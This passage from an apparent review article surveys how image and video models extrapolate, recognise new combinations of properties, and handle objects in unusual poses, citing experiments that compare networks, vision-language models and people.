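When two properties conflicted, the model kept the one further to the left in the order. Replacing the component that compresses the videos did not change this order. But most of these comparisons used only two extreme values of size or speed. With a wider range of values, the model usually preserved both size and speed, and a conflict between colour and size shifted the size only slightly. Colour and speed still conflicted strongly.

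Kang and colleagues suggest that their video models preserve colour over shape because they make whichever change alters the fewest pixels. Turning a blue ball into a blue square affects only the corners, whereas turning it red affects nearly every pixel. They checked this with blue balls and red rings, because a red ring can't become a red ball without large changes to the picture. The models no longer always preserved colour, and the ring became either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports the pixel explanation, although they did not measure the size of the changes directly. The video models' results may therefore not reflect a general preference for colour, even though the classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues tested also favoured it.

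### More images or more varied images?

More training images did little to improve extrapolation in the Visual Generative Lab either. When Sethi and colleagues increased the number from 10,000 to 80,000, accuracy outside the training range rose from 77.6% to 80.4% for size and fell from 81.2% to 64.2% for rotation. These scores come from a narrower set of new sizes than the main results. Both changes were within the variation between runs, as were those for position and count.

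Closer spacing helped more. Within 10° of the training range, models trained on every whole degree drew 99% of arrows correctly on average, compared with 71% for a model trained on every thirtieth degree. The 71% figure comes from a single run.

Variety also mattered more than quantity when models were tested on new combinations of shape and colour. Sethi and colleagues trained models on some of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colours, always with about 15,000 images in total. The models got both properties right on 38% of unseen combinations after training on 8 combinations, 90% after 16, and 100% after 24. Each combination had fewer images as the number of combinations grew, so the gain can't have come from seeing each one more often. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent benefit.

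Kang and colleagues found a similar trend in videos of more complicated scenes, each with a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object. They reserved ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. Human judges found 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of more variety from the effect of more data.

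Zhao and colleagues had already seen a similar change in older generators. When trained on 10 to 20 combinations of properties, the generators mostly reproduced them, but when trained on around 100, they produced many new ones. Neither a larger network nor more images per combination made much difference.

### Which bias is this, and can a better encoding change it?

Together, the experiments point to a bias towards outputs that resemble nearby training examples. This explains why models can fill small gaps but fail across large ones, and why they can extrapolate a short way past the training range before their errors grow. It also explains regression towards the mean, where a model blends many training examples and its outputs are pulled towards the middle of the range, and nearest-training behaviour, where a model follows only the closest examples and its outputs stop near the edge.

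Which values count as nearby depends on how the network encodes its input, and the experimenter can change the encoding. The default generators of Sethi and colleagues use a linear encoding, which multiplies the requested number by learned weights. As the radius increases, the code moves along a fairly smooth path, so the code for a radius of 22 naturally continues the pattern of those up to 20. A sinusoidal encoding, a standard way to mark word positions in language models, instead turns the number into many waves of different frequencies. The code then follows a long, winding path, and its course beyond radius 20 is harder to predict from the codes for smaller radii.

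Changing only this encoding reduced accuracy on sizes beyond the training range from 51.5% to 7.1%, the same score as the nearest-value rule. A third method, rotary encoding, scored 9.9%. The linear encoding also had the best average for position, rotation and count.

For angles, the linear encoding receives the sine and cosine, which place 359° next to 1°. Models with this encoding reached 68.0% accuracy beyond the training range, compared with 26.6% for those with the sinusoidal encoding. Sethi and colleagues' models for position and rotation together used an encoding that doesn't wrap around, and were trained on only four angles. When asked for a new angle, these models drew nearly every arrow at the nearest training angle. This may be partly due to the wide spacing of the training angles, rather than the encoding alone.

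The model did even worse when Sethi and colleagues replaced the number with a sentence stating it, encoded by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It still drew every trained size correctly, but its accuracy fell to 13.3% for sizes between the trained ones and to 0% for sizes beyond them. The nearest-value rule would score about 70% on the sizes in between, so this model had not even learned which sizes were close to each other. The result comes from a single run, but the difference is very large.

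Changes to the architecture had more mixed effects, and no design extrapolated best on every skill. Switching to a U-Net, an older convolutional design for diffusion models, raised accuracy on new counts from 52.5% to 79.6% but reduced it on new angles from 68.0% to 11.2%, which again matched the score of the nearest-value rule. A model about 14 times larger than the default had higher averages for position and count but not for size or rotation.

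Better information about the input doesn't always help. Kang and colleagues gave their video models the exact starting state of each collision, in numbers or in words, along with the opening frames. Errors outside the training range rose slightly with numbers and considerably with words. The frames already contained the necessary information, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the extra input made the models overfit the training data. In the Visual Generative Lab, by contrast, only the number specified what to draw.

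Most ready-made image generators take requests as text. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight of them for red circles between 10% and 90% as wide as the picture, and none matched the requested size more often than chance. When the requested width rose by 10 percentage points, the drawn width rose by less than one point on average. FLUX.2 klein, a 2026 model and the best of the eight, did much better on other requests, with 89% accuracy for position, 74% for arrow direction and 58% for count. The training data are unknown, so the failures on size could be due to missing examples as much as to the use of text.

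## Do networks recognise familiar properties in new combinations?

Networks often mislabel new combinations of properties, even when each property appeared many times in training. Their success depends on which combinations they trained on and on whether they process each property separately.

In 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to name the properties of objects in six datasets, which were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D, CLEVR, I-RAVEN and Cars3D. I-RAVEN contains simple drawn shapes from a visual reasoning test, and Cars3D contains renderings of 183 types of car from different angles. Most of the models were standard image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another.

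In the main tests, each model had to name three to six properties per image, and an answer counted as correct only if all of them were right. A network that named each of six properties correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would therefore score only about 40%.

### Which combinations are missing?

These tests generally get harder as the compositional similarity index, c, falls. At c = 2, the network has seen every pair of values together, while at c = 1 some pairs are missing from training.

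The table compares ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with separate networks, one for each property. The scores are percentages of correct answers on new combinations, averaged over three runs. On familiar combinations, both designs scored above 90% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Properties to name | ResNet-18, c = 1 | ResNet-18, c = 2 | Separate networks, c = 1 | Separate networks, c = 2 |
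|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 4 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 61.3 | 99.6 |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 85.5 | 100.0 | 96.1 | 100.0 |
| MPI3D | 6 | 41.6 | 55.6 | 70.8 | 66.8 |
| CLEVR | 4 | 24.7 | 45.5 | 54.0 | 78.5 |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 76.1 | 96.2 |
| Cars3D | 3 | 33.9 | 51.0 | 46.7 | 71.3 |

ResNet-18 did better at c = 2 than at c = 1 on all six datasets, and the separate networks did so on all but MPI3D. The share of images used for training stayed at about 60%, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. At c = 0, every model of both designs got less than 0.1% of the answers right.

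Accuracy did not always rise with c. On MPI3D, ResNet-18 scored 95% at c = 3, 66% at c = 4 and 96% at c = 5, and most other models showed a similar dip. The dip may be due to the different ranges of values withheld at each c.

The team trained ResNet-101, a deeper network, for up to 240 times as long on three datasets, but it still did not learn to generalise. Starting from a version pretrained on ImageNet photographs lowered ResNet-101's score on every dataset at c = 1, and its average fell from 41% to 23%. The test images look very different from ImageNet photographs, so pretraining on more suitable images might still help.

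Some pairs of properties were especially hard. When the team withheld one pair at a time, 14 of 18 standard models scored 0% on new combinations of shape and size in dSprites, and the best scored 18%. Separate networks averaged 84%, but their scores varied widely between runs. Shape and size were also difficult in other datasets. Camposampiero and colleagues suspect that the two properties interact in the image. For example, enlarging a heart changes different pixels from enlarging a square.

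### Keeping properties apart

A standard classifier predicts every property from one shared set of features, some of which may encode combinations such as "large cube". Giving each property its own network removes the need for shared features, and at c = 1 it raised the average score from 36% to 67%.

The separate networks also use a different method to turn their final features into answers, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separating the networks. That method helped considerably on dSprites but made little difference on most of the other datasets the team checked.

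Separate networks can still confuse properties. If large hearts are missing from training, a heart in the training data is more likely than other shapes to be small, so shape gives some information about size. A network trained only to predict size can learn to use this information, and it will then tend to underestimate the size of a large heart.

Separate networks are also expensive, because every additional property requires another complete network. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which share most of their weights:

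1. Each property has its own small encoder, which processes the image first. In the version they tested, this is a copy of the network's first layer.
2. A shared network processes the output of each encoder in a separate pass.
3. A small classifier for each property turns the result into an answer.

When the model misnames a colour, training adjusts the colour encoder but not the shape encoder. Training also adjusts the shared network, so the design encourages the model to separate colour from shape but doesn't guarantee it.

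At c = 1, Attribute Invariant Networks scored 23.43 percentage points higher than ResNet-18 on average, about three-quarters of the gain from fully separate networks. They needed 6.4% to 16% more weights than ResNet-18. Camposampiero and colleagues report an increase of 300% to 600% for separate networks, but using three to six networks instead of one adds about 200% to 500%. The new design saves less computation than weights, because the shared network must run once for every property.

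Accuracy rose from 11.3% to 66.2% on I-RAVEN, but only from 33.9% to 43.9% on Cars3D and from 41.6% to 54.0% on MPI3D. DenseNet-161, a standard convolutional network with many more layers, reached 57.9% on MPI3D without such separation.

### Object category and viewpoint

The advantage of separate networks also appears in more realistic images. Suppose a network has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. Can it recognise a Thunderbird from the side and also name the viewpoint? In 2021, Madan, Henry and colleagues, in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested this with four main datasets:

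| Dataset | Images | Combinations | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-2M | Photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable | 6 categories × 6 viewpoints | 70,000 |
| Biased-Cars | Realistic renderings of cars in city scenes | 5 models × 5 viewpoints | 3,400 |
| MNIST-Position | Handwritten digits in different places | 9 digits × 9 positions | 54,000 |
| MNIST-Scale | Handwritten digits of different sizes | 9 digits × 9 sizes | 54,000 |

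In one study, researchers withheld a different viewpoint for each category. They trained networks from scratch on varying shares of the remaining category-viewpoint combinations, keeping the total number of images constant. As the share grew, accuracy rose substantially on the withheld combinations and fell somewhat on familiar ones. Sethi and colleagues later found a similar benefit from more varied combinations in diffusion models.

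Madan and colleagues tested whether adding combinations helped only by bringing the training viewpoints closer to the withheld ones. They started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose, so variety itself helped.

They also compared a network that shared its convolutional layers between the two tasks with a pair of separate networks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did much better on withheld ones, across five types of convolutional network. On Biased-Cars, separate networks beat even a shared one with eight times as many units, so size does not explain their advantage.

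In a further experiment, the two tasks shared only the early layers and then split into separate branches. Networks that split later did worse on new combinations. Attribute Invariant Networks have nearly the opposite design, with separate first layers followed by shared weights, yet they also improve on standard networks. In all the successful designs, each property has its own set of features throughout the network, even if the same weights compute them. This may matter more than having separate weights.

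#### Selective and invariant units

Madan and colleagues also looked for units that respond to one category from every viewpoint, or to one viewpoint for every category. They scored each unit for selectivity and invariance. For a category, the scores are:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

Here a is the unit's average response to its preferred category and b is its average response to the others, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest and lowest responses are across viewpoints of the preferred category. A unit's specialisation is the square root of the product of its selectivity and invariance.

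For example, a unit's response to Thunderbirds might average 0.9 and range from 0.8 to 1.0 across viewpoints, while its response to other cars averages 0.1. The unit's selectivity and invariance are both 0.8, so its specialisation is also 0.8. A unit that responds only to a Thunderbird seen from the front would not help to recognise the same car from the side. Its selectivity is 1 but its invariance is 0, so its specialisation is 0.

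Specialisation, much like accuracy on new combinations, rose when training included a larger share of the combinations and was higher in separate networks. Most of the difference came from invariance. This fits the idea that specialised units help networks generalise, but the evidence is only correlational, because Madan and colleagues did not change the units' specialisation directly to see whether accuracy changed too.

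One of their experiments gives more direct evidence that invariance matters. ResNet-18 ends with a pooling step that averages each feature over the whole image, making the result less dependent on position. When they removed this step, the network's accuracy at recognising digits in new positions dropped to baseline.

### What structure must an image encoding have?

More varied combinations may help because they change how a network represents images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data separately, and found that diversity, rather than amount, improved performance on new combinations. With more combinations in training, networks increasingly represented an image as a sum of parts, one for each property. The researchers also proved that a network with this structure can generalise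 perfectly from only a few combinations.

In their 2026 paper on vision embedding models, Uselis and colleagues asked whether such a structure is necessary as well as helpful. An embedding model turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. A linear probe is a simple classifier that separates these points with a flat boundary, for example with red objects on one side and blue ones on the other.

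Their main theorem covers properties with two values each. The embedding model stays fixed, and only the probes are trained, using gradient descent and a standard classification loss. The theorem also assumes that:

- the probes name every combination correctly, whichever permitted training set they learned from; and
- probes trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every image.

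The permitted sets are either all the small sets described earlier, with one starting combination and one variant for each property, or all sets with exactly one more than half of the possible combinations.

Under these assumptions, the embedding must be a sum of one vector for each property. Changing a red circle to blue therefore moves the embedding the same distance in the same direction as changing a red square to blue. The movement for colour must also be at right angles to the movements for shape and size.

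The reason is that, with enough training, gradient descent brings a probe close to the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. If every permitted training set has to give the same result, all the red points must lie equally far from the colour boundary, and so must all the blue points. Changing an object's size then moves its point parallel to that boundary, while changing its colour moves the point straight across it, at right angles to the first movement.

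The requirement of equal probabilities is strong, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. The theorem would not apply to probes that named every combination correctly but with different levels of confidence. The "requires" in the paper's title therefore applies to a stricter kind of success than high accuracy.

#### How close do existing models come?

Uselis and colleagues tested versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They used animal renderings from *PUG*, as well as dSprites and MPI3D. To find the vector for "red", for example, they averaged the embeddings of all red objects. They then scored how well sums of these vectors reproduced the part of the embeddings that the probes used, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

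The trained models scored about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They came closer to meeting the right-angle condition, with an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different properties, where 0 means a right angle. Directions in a space with many dimensions are often nearly at right angles by chance, but an untrained network scored 0.32, so training seems to have made a difference.

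Models that came closer to the sum structure also did better on new combinations. The team trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The relationship held in all three datasets and when they varied the share of combinations used for training. Still, better models might score higher on both measures for some other reason, and both measures rely on the same probes, so they are not fully independent.

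In addition, although the probes were not trained on the test combinations, CLIP and the other models may have been trained on similar ones. These results therefore show how easily a probe can use an existing representation, rather than how well the whole model handles new combinations.

### Architecture or variety?

Both architecture and variety in the training data improve performance on new combinations, and neither consistently matters more. In a rough comparison based on scores from Camposampiero and colleagues, separate networks trained without some pairs of values did better on I-RAVEN, MPI3D and CLEVR than a ResNet-18 trained on every pair, but worse on dSprites, Shapes3D and Cars3D. The benefits can also add up, as in the experiments by Madan and colleagues, where separate networks did better than shared ones and improved further with more varied training combinations.

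Separating properties through architecture is harder outside the laboratory, because the designer has to list the properties in advance and label them in the training images. That is easy for dSprites but not for photographs from the web. Varied training data doesn't require such a list, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with ten values each give ten billion combinations. No dataset can cover them all, so variety is most useful when it leads a network to represent properties separately, which reduces the number of combinations it needs in training.

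## Do models recognise familiar objects in unusual poses?

Image classifiers often misname familiar objects in unusual poses, such as a bus lying on its side. Larger training sets have reduced these errors, and by 2024 one family of vision-language models nearly matched people on one such test. Newer models are still poor at judging how far an object has rotated, which is a different skill from naming it.

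Madan and colleagues, in their tests of category and viewpoint, trained networks on every viewpoint but not on every category from every viewpoint. An upside-down bus is a harder case because photographs rarely show any vehicle upside down.

### Searching for poses that cause errors

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a renderer to look for images that classifiers get wrong. They bought about 100 3D object models and kept the 30 best, each from a different traffic-related ImageNet category, such as school bus or traffic light. Their main classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It recognised 83% of the renderings in ordinary views, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so unrealistic rendering can't explain most of its errors on unusual poses.

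They then placed each object at random angles, positions and distances against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these poses. Rotation explains only part of this result, because the random poses also included distant objects, which look small, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera.

Another experiment started from poses that the classifier had recognised and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The figures below are medians.

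| Parameter changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of apparent size |
| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Tilting sideways (roll) | 81% | 9.17° |

Even smaller changes might have caused errors, since the experiment tried only random values. But the starting poses came from the small minority that the classifier had recognised, and many of them may already have been close to being misclassified.

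Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. They started from a promising random pose, nudged each parameter up and down, and measured how the probability of the chosen label changed. They then adjusted the pose slightly to raise this probability, and repeated the process 100 times. For the median combination of object and label, the search succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a purely random search.

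AlexNet, an older network, misnamed 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misnamed with high confidence. This is only weak evidence of a shared weakness, because AlexNet also misnamed 99.67% of random poses. The wrong labels given by ResNet-50 are better evidence. When it misnamed a pose that Inception-v3 had misnamed with high confidence, it gave the same wrong label 27.7% of the time, although about 1,000 labels were possible.

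Training on difficult poses helped mostly with the objects used in training. After AlexNet trained on renderings of the 30 objects as well as ordinary photographs, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects it had not trained on, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what these particular objects look like from many angles, rather than how rotation changes the appearance of a whole category. It had little opportunity to learn the more general pattern because the training renderings used only one 3D model for each category.

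### Which networks cope best?

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 networks on 17 rendered objects. Accuracy on rotated objects was on average 29.5 points lower than on renderings within 10° of upright, and the drop for individual networks ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. These drops are much smaller than the near-total failure in the earlier study, but the test was also easier, because each object stayed the same size and rotated about only one axis at a time.

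The best network was Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images. Networks trained on larger datasets generally did better, while architecture and training objective made little difference. But a large dataset was not enough on its own. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on far less data, and SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, did not beat Noisy Student.

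Noisy Student, whose training had included artificially rotated photographs, performed very well when the experimenters rotated a whole image but less well when they turned the object in depth. Unlike rotating a photograph, turning an object in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others, so it is much harder to simulate with existing photographs. All the networks did worst when an object was turned 90° from upright in depth.

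Weaker networks recognised rotated objects better when the background stayed upright, probably because they used the background to help identify the object. The strongest networks did better when the background rotated with the object, which suggests that a mismatch between the two made recognition harder.

Abbas and Deny also rotated objects about all three axes and changed their size at the same time. For most networks, a simple formula predicted the accuracy well:

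accuracy on rotated and resized objects = accuracy on rotated objects × accuracy on resized objects

A network with 80% accuracy on each change alone would therefore get about 64% when both occurred together, as expected if the two changes caused errors independently. Separate tests would not reveal this combined effect, as with the orange that the classifier missed only at one combination of zoom and background.

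The effect was smaller with real objects. On about 10,000 images from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories. Four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the video images as on the photographs. But people walking around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the video images contain fewer unusual poses than the renderings.

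### How do models compare with people?

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and models on the same images. They took 3D models of 51 everyday objects and animals from Sketchfab, a public website, and rendered each one upright and in 180 random orientations, without a background. For each object, they then chose one rotated image that the network Noisy Student recognised and, if there was one, another that it did not. Noisy Student recognised six of the objects in every orientation, so the final set had 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that it got right and 45 that it got wrong.

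Each question offered two names, one of them correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The other name was usually Noisy Student's wrong answer or, if Noisy Student had been right, its second choice.

The 24 human participants each saw every object in only one pose. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering mask of coloured noise then covered the image for half a second before the two names appeared. In a further test, participants saw the images again for as long as they liked, and took about two seconds on average to answer. The study tested five image-only networks and seven vision-language models, but not Noisy Student.

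| Participants or model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited viewing | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 100% | 79.7% |
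| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited viewing time, rotation made no difference to people's accuracy, but it reduced the image-only networks' accuracy by more than 30 points. Part of this gap arose because some of the rotated images were chosen for having fooled a network. The image-only networks averaged 54.2% on those images, compared with 80.0% on the other rotated images. But a gap remained even on the rotated images that Noisy Student had recognised, where people were right nearly every time and the best image-only network scored 82%.

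Gemini's scores show that a model can match people on this test, but not how it does so. Google's training data may have included images of the 3D models, which were available online, or it may have included more rotated objects than other companies' data. Changing the wording of the prompt also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the images that had fooled Noisy Student from 95% to 91%, a difference of about two images.

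#### Similar scores, different mistakes

People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds did about as well on rotated objects as the image-only networks. If they had also failed on the same images, this would suggest that the networks work like the first moments of human vision. Ollikka and colleagues tested this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

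Two viewers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of images. If they actually agree on 79%, then κ = (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The networks' errors agreed with one another significantly more than with people's. For example, all the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, but most people did not. People did worse than the networks on a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that networks rely on details and people on overall structure, but they based this on looking through examples and did not vary detail and structure separately.

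The human data also limit this comparison. People's errors were less predictable than the networks', which restricts how closely any network could match them. Each person saw only a third of the images, so each "human" in this analysis combined the responses of three people.

### Do people need extra processing time?

Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising an object in an unusual pose takes additional mental processing, which the mask interrupts. They discuss three possible explanations:

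- The brain may need time to collect enough evidence from a noisy signal.
- Later visual areas may send signals back to earlier ones, a process called recurrence. Other studies suggest that this begins after about 80 milliseconds and that masks disrupt it.
- The visual system may work with other parts of the brain, for example to move the eyes across the object. This probably starts too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

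Some independent evidence supports the idea that people take longer to recognise objects in unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which people took longer to name sketches of everyday objects the further the sketches were rotated from upright.

Their evidence is strongest for the shorter exposures. Going from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised accuracy by 18.6 points for rotated objects and 7.8 for upright ones, with the same mask and kind of question. But upright accuracy reached 98%, so it had little room to rise further. Rotated objects may benefit more from extra time just because they are harder to recognise, not because they need a special process. One could test this by blurring upright images until people recognise them only 70% of the time at 40 milliseconds. If accuracy on these images then rose as much at 150 milliseconds as it did for rotated objects, the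 benefit of extra time would not be specific to pose.

The improvement from 88.4% to 98.9% with unlimited viewing is weaker evidence that extra time helps, because there was also no mask, the two names were visible from the start, and the participants had already seen every image once. If new participants saw each image for two seconds, followed by a mask and the names, and still scored near 88%, then time would not explain this part of the improvement.

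Longer exposure gives people both more visual information and more time to process it. Showing the image for 40 milliseconds and delaying the mask would help to separate these effects. If accuracy stayed near 70%, viewing time would matter more than processing time.

Gemini succeeded with answers of one or two words, so a model can apparently recognise these objects without working through the problem in writing. This is only weak evidence about how people do it. The objects were also familiar, so the experiment didn't test how people recognise a newly learned object from a new view.

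### Naming a rotated object and judging its rotation

In most recent tests, vision-language models have to judge the rotation itself rather than name the object. A model can ignore an object's pose when naming it, but has to keep track of pose to judge a rotation. A model that represented an object identically from every angle could name it perfectly but couldn't tell whether it had turned.

The closest 2026 test of naming appears to be in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026). Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to choose the right name from seven options for pictures turned by 90°, 180° or 270°. They scored between 94.5% and 100% on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The test was easy because the models also saw an upright picture and the pictures were rotated only in the image plane. It doesn't show whether newer models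 would match Gemini 1.5 on objects turned in depth.

At least one smaller model still makes serious naming errors. In an example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3 correctly described a portrait of an elderly man, but called him a proboscis monkey when the picture was on its side and a gorilla when it was upside down. This is only one portrait, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

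#### Is one picture a rotation of the other?

Qiu and colleagues showed models similar pairs of pictures and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had named every photograph correctly, scored 50.25%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5%.

Written characters were harder, even for the stronger models. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The table shows how often each model recognised that one character was a rotation of another, at angles from 10° to 90°.

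| Model | Printed English letters | Handwritten English letters | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.4% | 39.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 37.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.6% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The models' main error was to answer "no" too often. They rarely mistook two different characters for rotations of each other, although GPT-5.2 did so for 19% of such pairs from Omniglot.

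Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising what a picture shows instead of comparing shapes. Most of the models did better on photographs than on sketches, which fits this conclusion. But GPT-5.2 recognised more rotations in Omniglot, which includes many rare scripts, than in printed English, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

Part of the problem may be how the models interpret the question. Two worked examples raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam characters from 34.0% to 85.1%, while its accuracy on different characters fell only from 93.6% to 91.5%. The model could evidently make most of these comparisons, but did not do so reliably without the examples. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

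#### How far has the object turned?

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OR-Bench, which tests models with questions about real objects rotated in depth. It uses product photographs taken at every 5° of a turntable's rotation, so the true angle is always known. The team removed objects that look too similar from different sides, which left 73. All the rotations are about the vertical axis.

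| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object rotated? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the angle small, medium or large? (chance 33.3%) | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Is it below, equal to or above 90°? (chance 33.3%) | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of nine angles is it? (chance 11.1%) | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

People also found exact angles difficult, but their wrong answers were usually close, such as confusing 30° with 45°. By contrast, three open models examined closely gave 0°, 90° or 180° in at least 91.8% of their answers, and closed models showed a similar pattern. The open models chose 90° for most of the rotated objects, whatever the true angle, so simple rounding can't explain the pattern. They also gave almost the same range of answers when they received no images. Their answers seem to come mainly from a bias towards familiar numbers, probably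 learned from text.

The models encode some information about the angle that they fail to use. On the question about small, medium and large angles, linear probes that read a model's internal state just before it answered scored 15.4 to 31.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. That was 17.3 to 19.2 points above the models' own answers. Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder to extract this kind of information and add it to the prompt as text. Average accuracy over OR-Bench's eight tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points in the three models they tried, but stayed well below the human average of 81.8%.

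Models have trouble identifying the direction of a rotation as well as its size. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 received images of an object before and after a 15° rotation, and identified the direction correctly in only one condition. When the object turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably tell whether a single photograph had been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°.

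Some failures on rotation questions are not mainly visual. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine small open models a short string of characters and asked what it would become if turned upside down. The best model got 6.14% right, although most of the models could read both the original and the rotated string when shown them. Text-only models, given the characters as text, also did much worse at predicting the rotated string than at reading it, so poor visual perception can't be the only cause.

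Recognising a place from a new viewpoint involves a similar difficulty, but a frontier model has done much better at it than open models. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), none of 14 open models scored above 31% when the viewpoint moved by at least 45°, and chance was 25%. GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every scene from the original viewpoint, and its accuracy from new viewpoints ranged from 15% to 75%, depending on the condition.

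### A possible remedy: learning the rotation itself

Collecting photographs of every object from every angle would be impractical. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tried instead to have a network learn what one small rotation does to its internal representation, so that it could repeat the step to handle larger ones. The aim is a property called equivariance:

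f(T<sup>k</sup>x) = φ<sup>k</sup>f(x)

Here x is an image, T<sup>k</sup> rotates it by k steps, and the encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers. The operator φ is a matrix that changes those numbers in the same way for each step. Encoding the rotated image should give the same result as encoding the original image and applying φ k times.

Dinh and Deny used blue handwritten digits on a random checkerboard, rotated in steps of 36°. They left out the digit 9 because it looks like an upside-down 6. In one version of the method, they fixed φ in advance. The encoder's 70 numbers form seven groups of ten, and φ moves each number to the next place in its group, with the last moving to the first. Applying φ ten times therefore returns every number to its original place, just as ten rotations of 36° make a full turn. In the other version, the network learned φ from the images. Training encouraged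 φ to return to the start after 70 steps, so Dinh and Deny did not have to specify that a full turn takes ten.

The method works as follows:

1. In training, the network receives two copies of a digit, rotated by different known amounts.
2. It encodes each copy and applies the inverse of φ to undo the rotation. A copy turned by two steps, for example, needs two inverse steps.
3. Training brings the two results closer together and teaches a classifier to name the digit from one of them.
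4. At test time the angle is unknown, so the network tries every possible number of steps. It keeps the result that best matches a set of reference examples whose rotations have already been undone, and passes it to the classifier.

The training images covered only rotations from −72° to 72°. A rotation of 144° was new, but it equals four steps of 36°, so the network could undo it by repeating an operation it already had. The table compares this method with the same encoder and classifier without φ.

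| Model | Accuracy at trained angles | Accuracy at new angles |
|---|---|---|
| No operator | 74.5–79.0% | 25.2–31.7% |
| Fixed operator, angle unknown | 86.7–87.0% | 85.8–86.6% |
| Learned operator, angle unknown | 85.4–89.3% | 85.6–87.4% |
| Learned operator, angle supplied | 96.0–96.3% | 95.3–96.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed outside the training range, unlike in earlier extrapolation tests of ordinary networks. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong angle, since accuracy rose to about 96% when the network received the correct angle.

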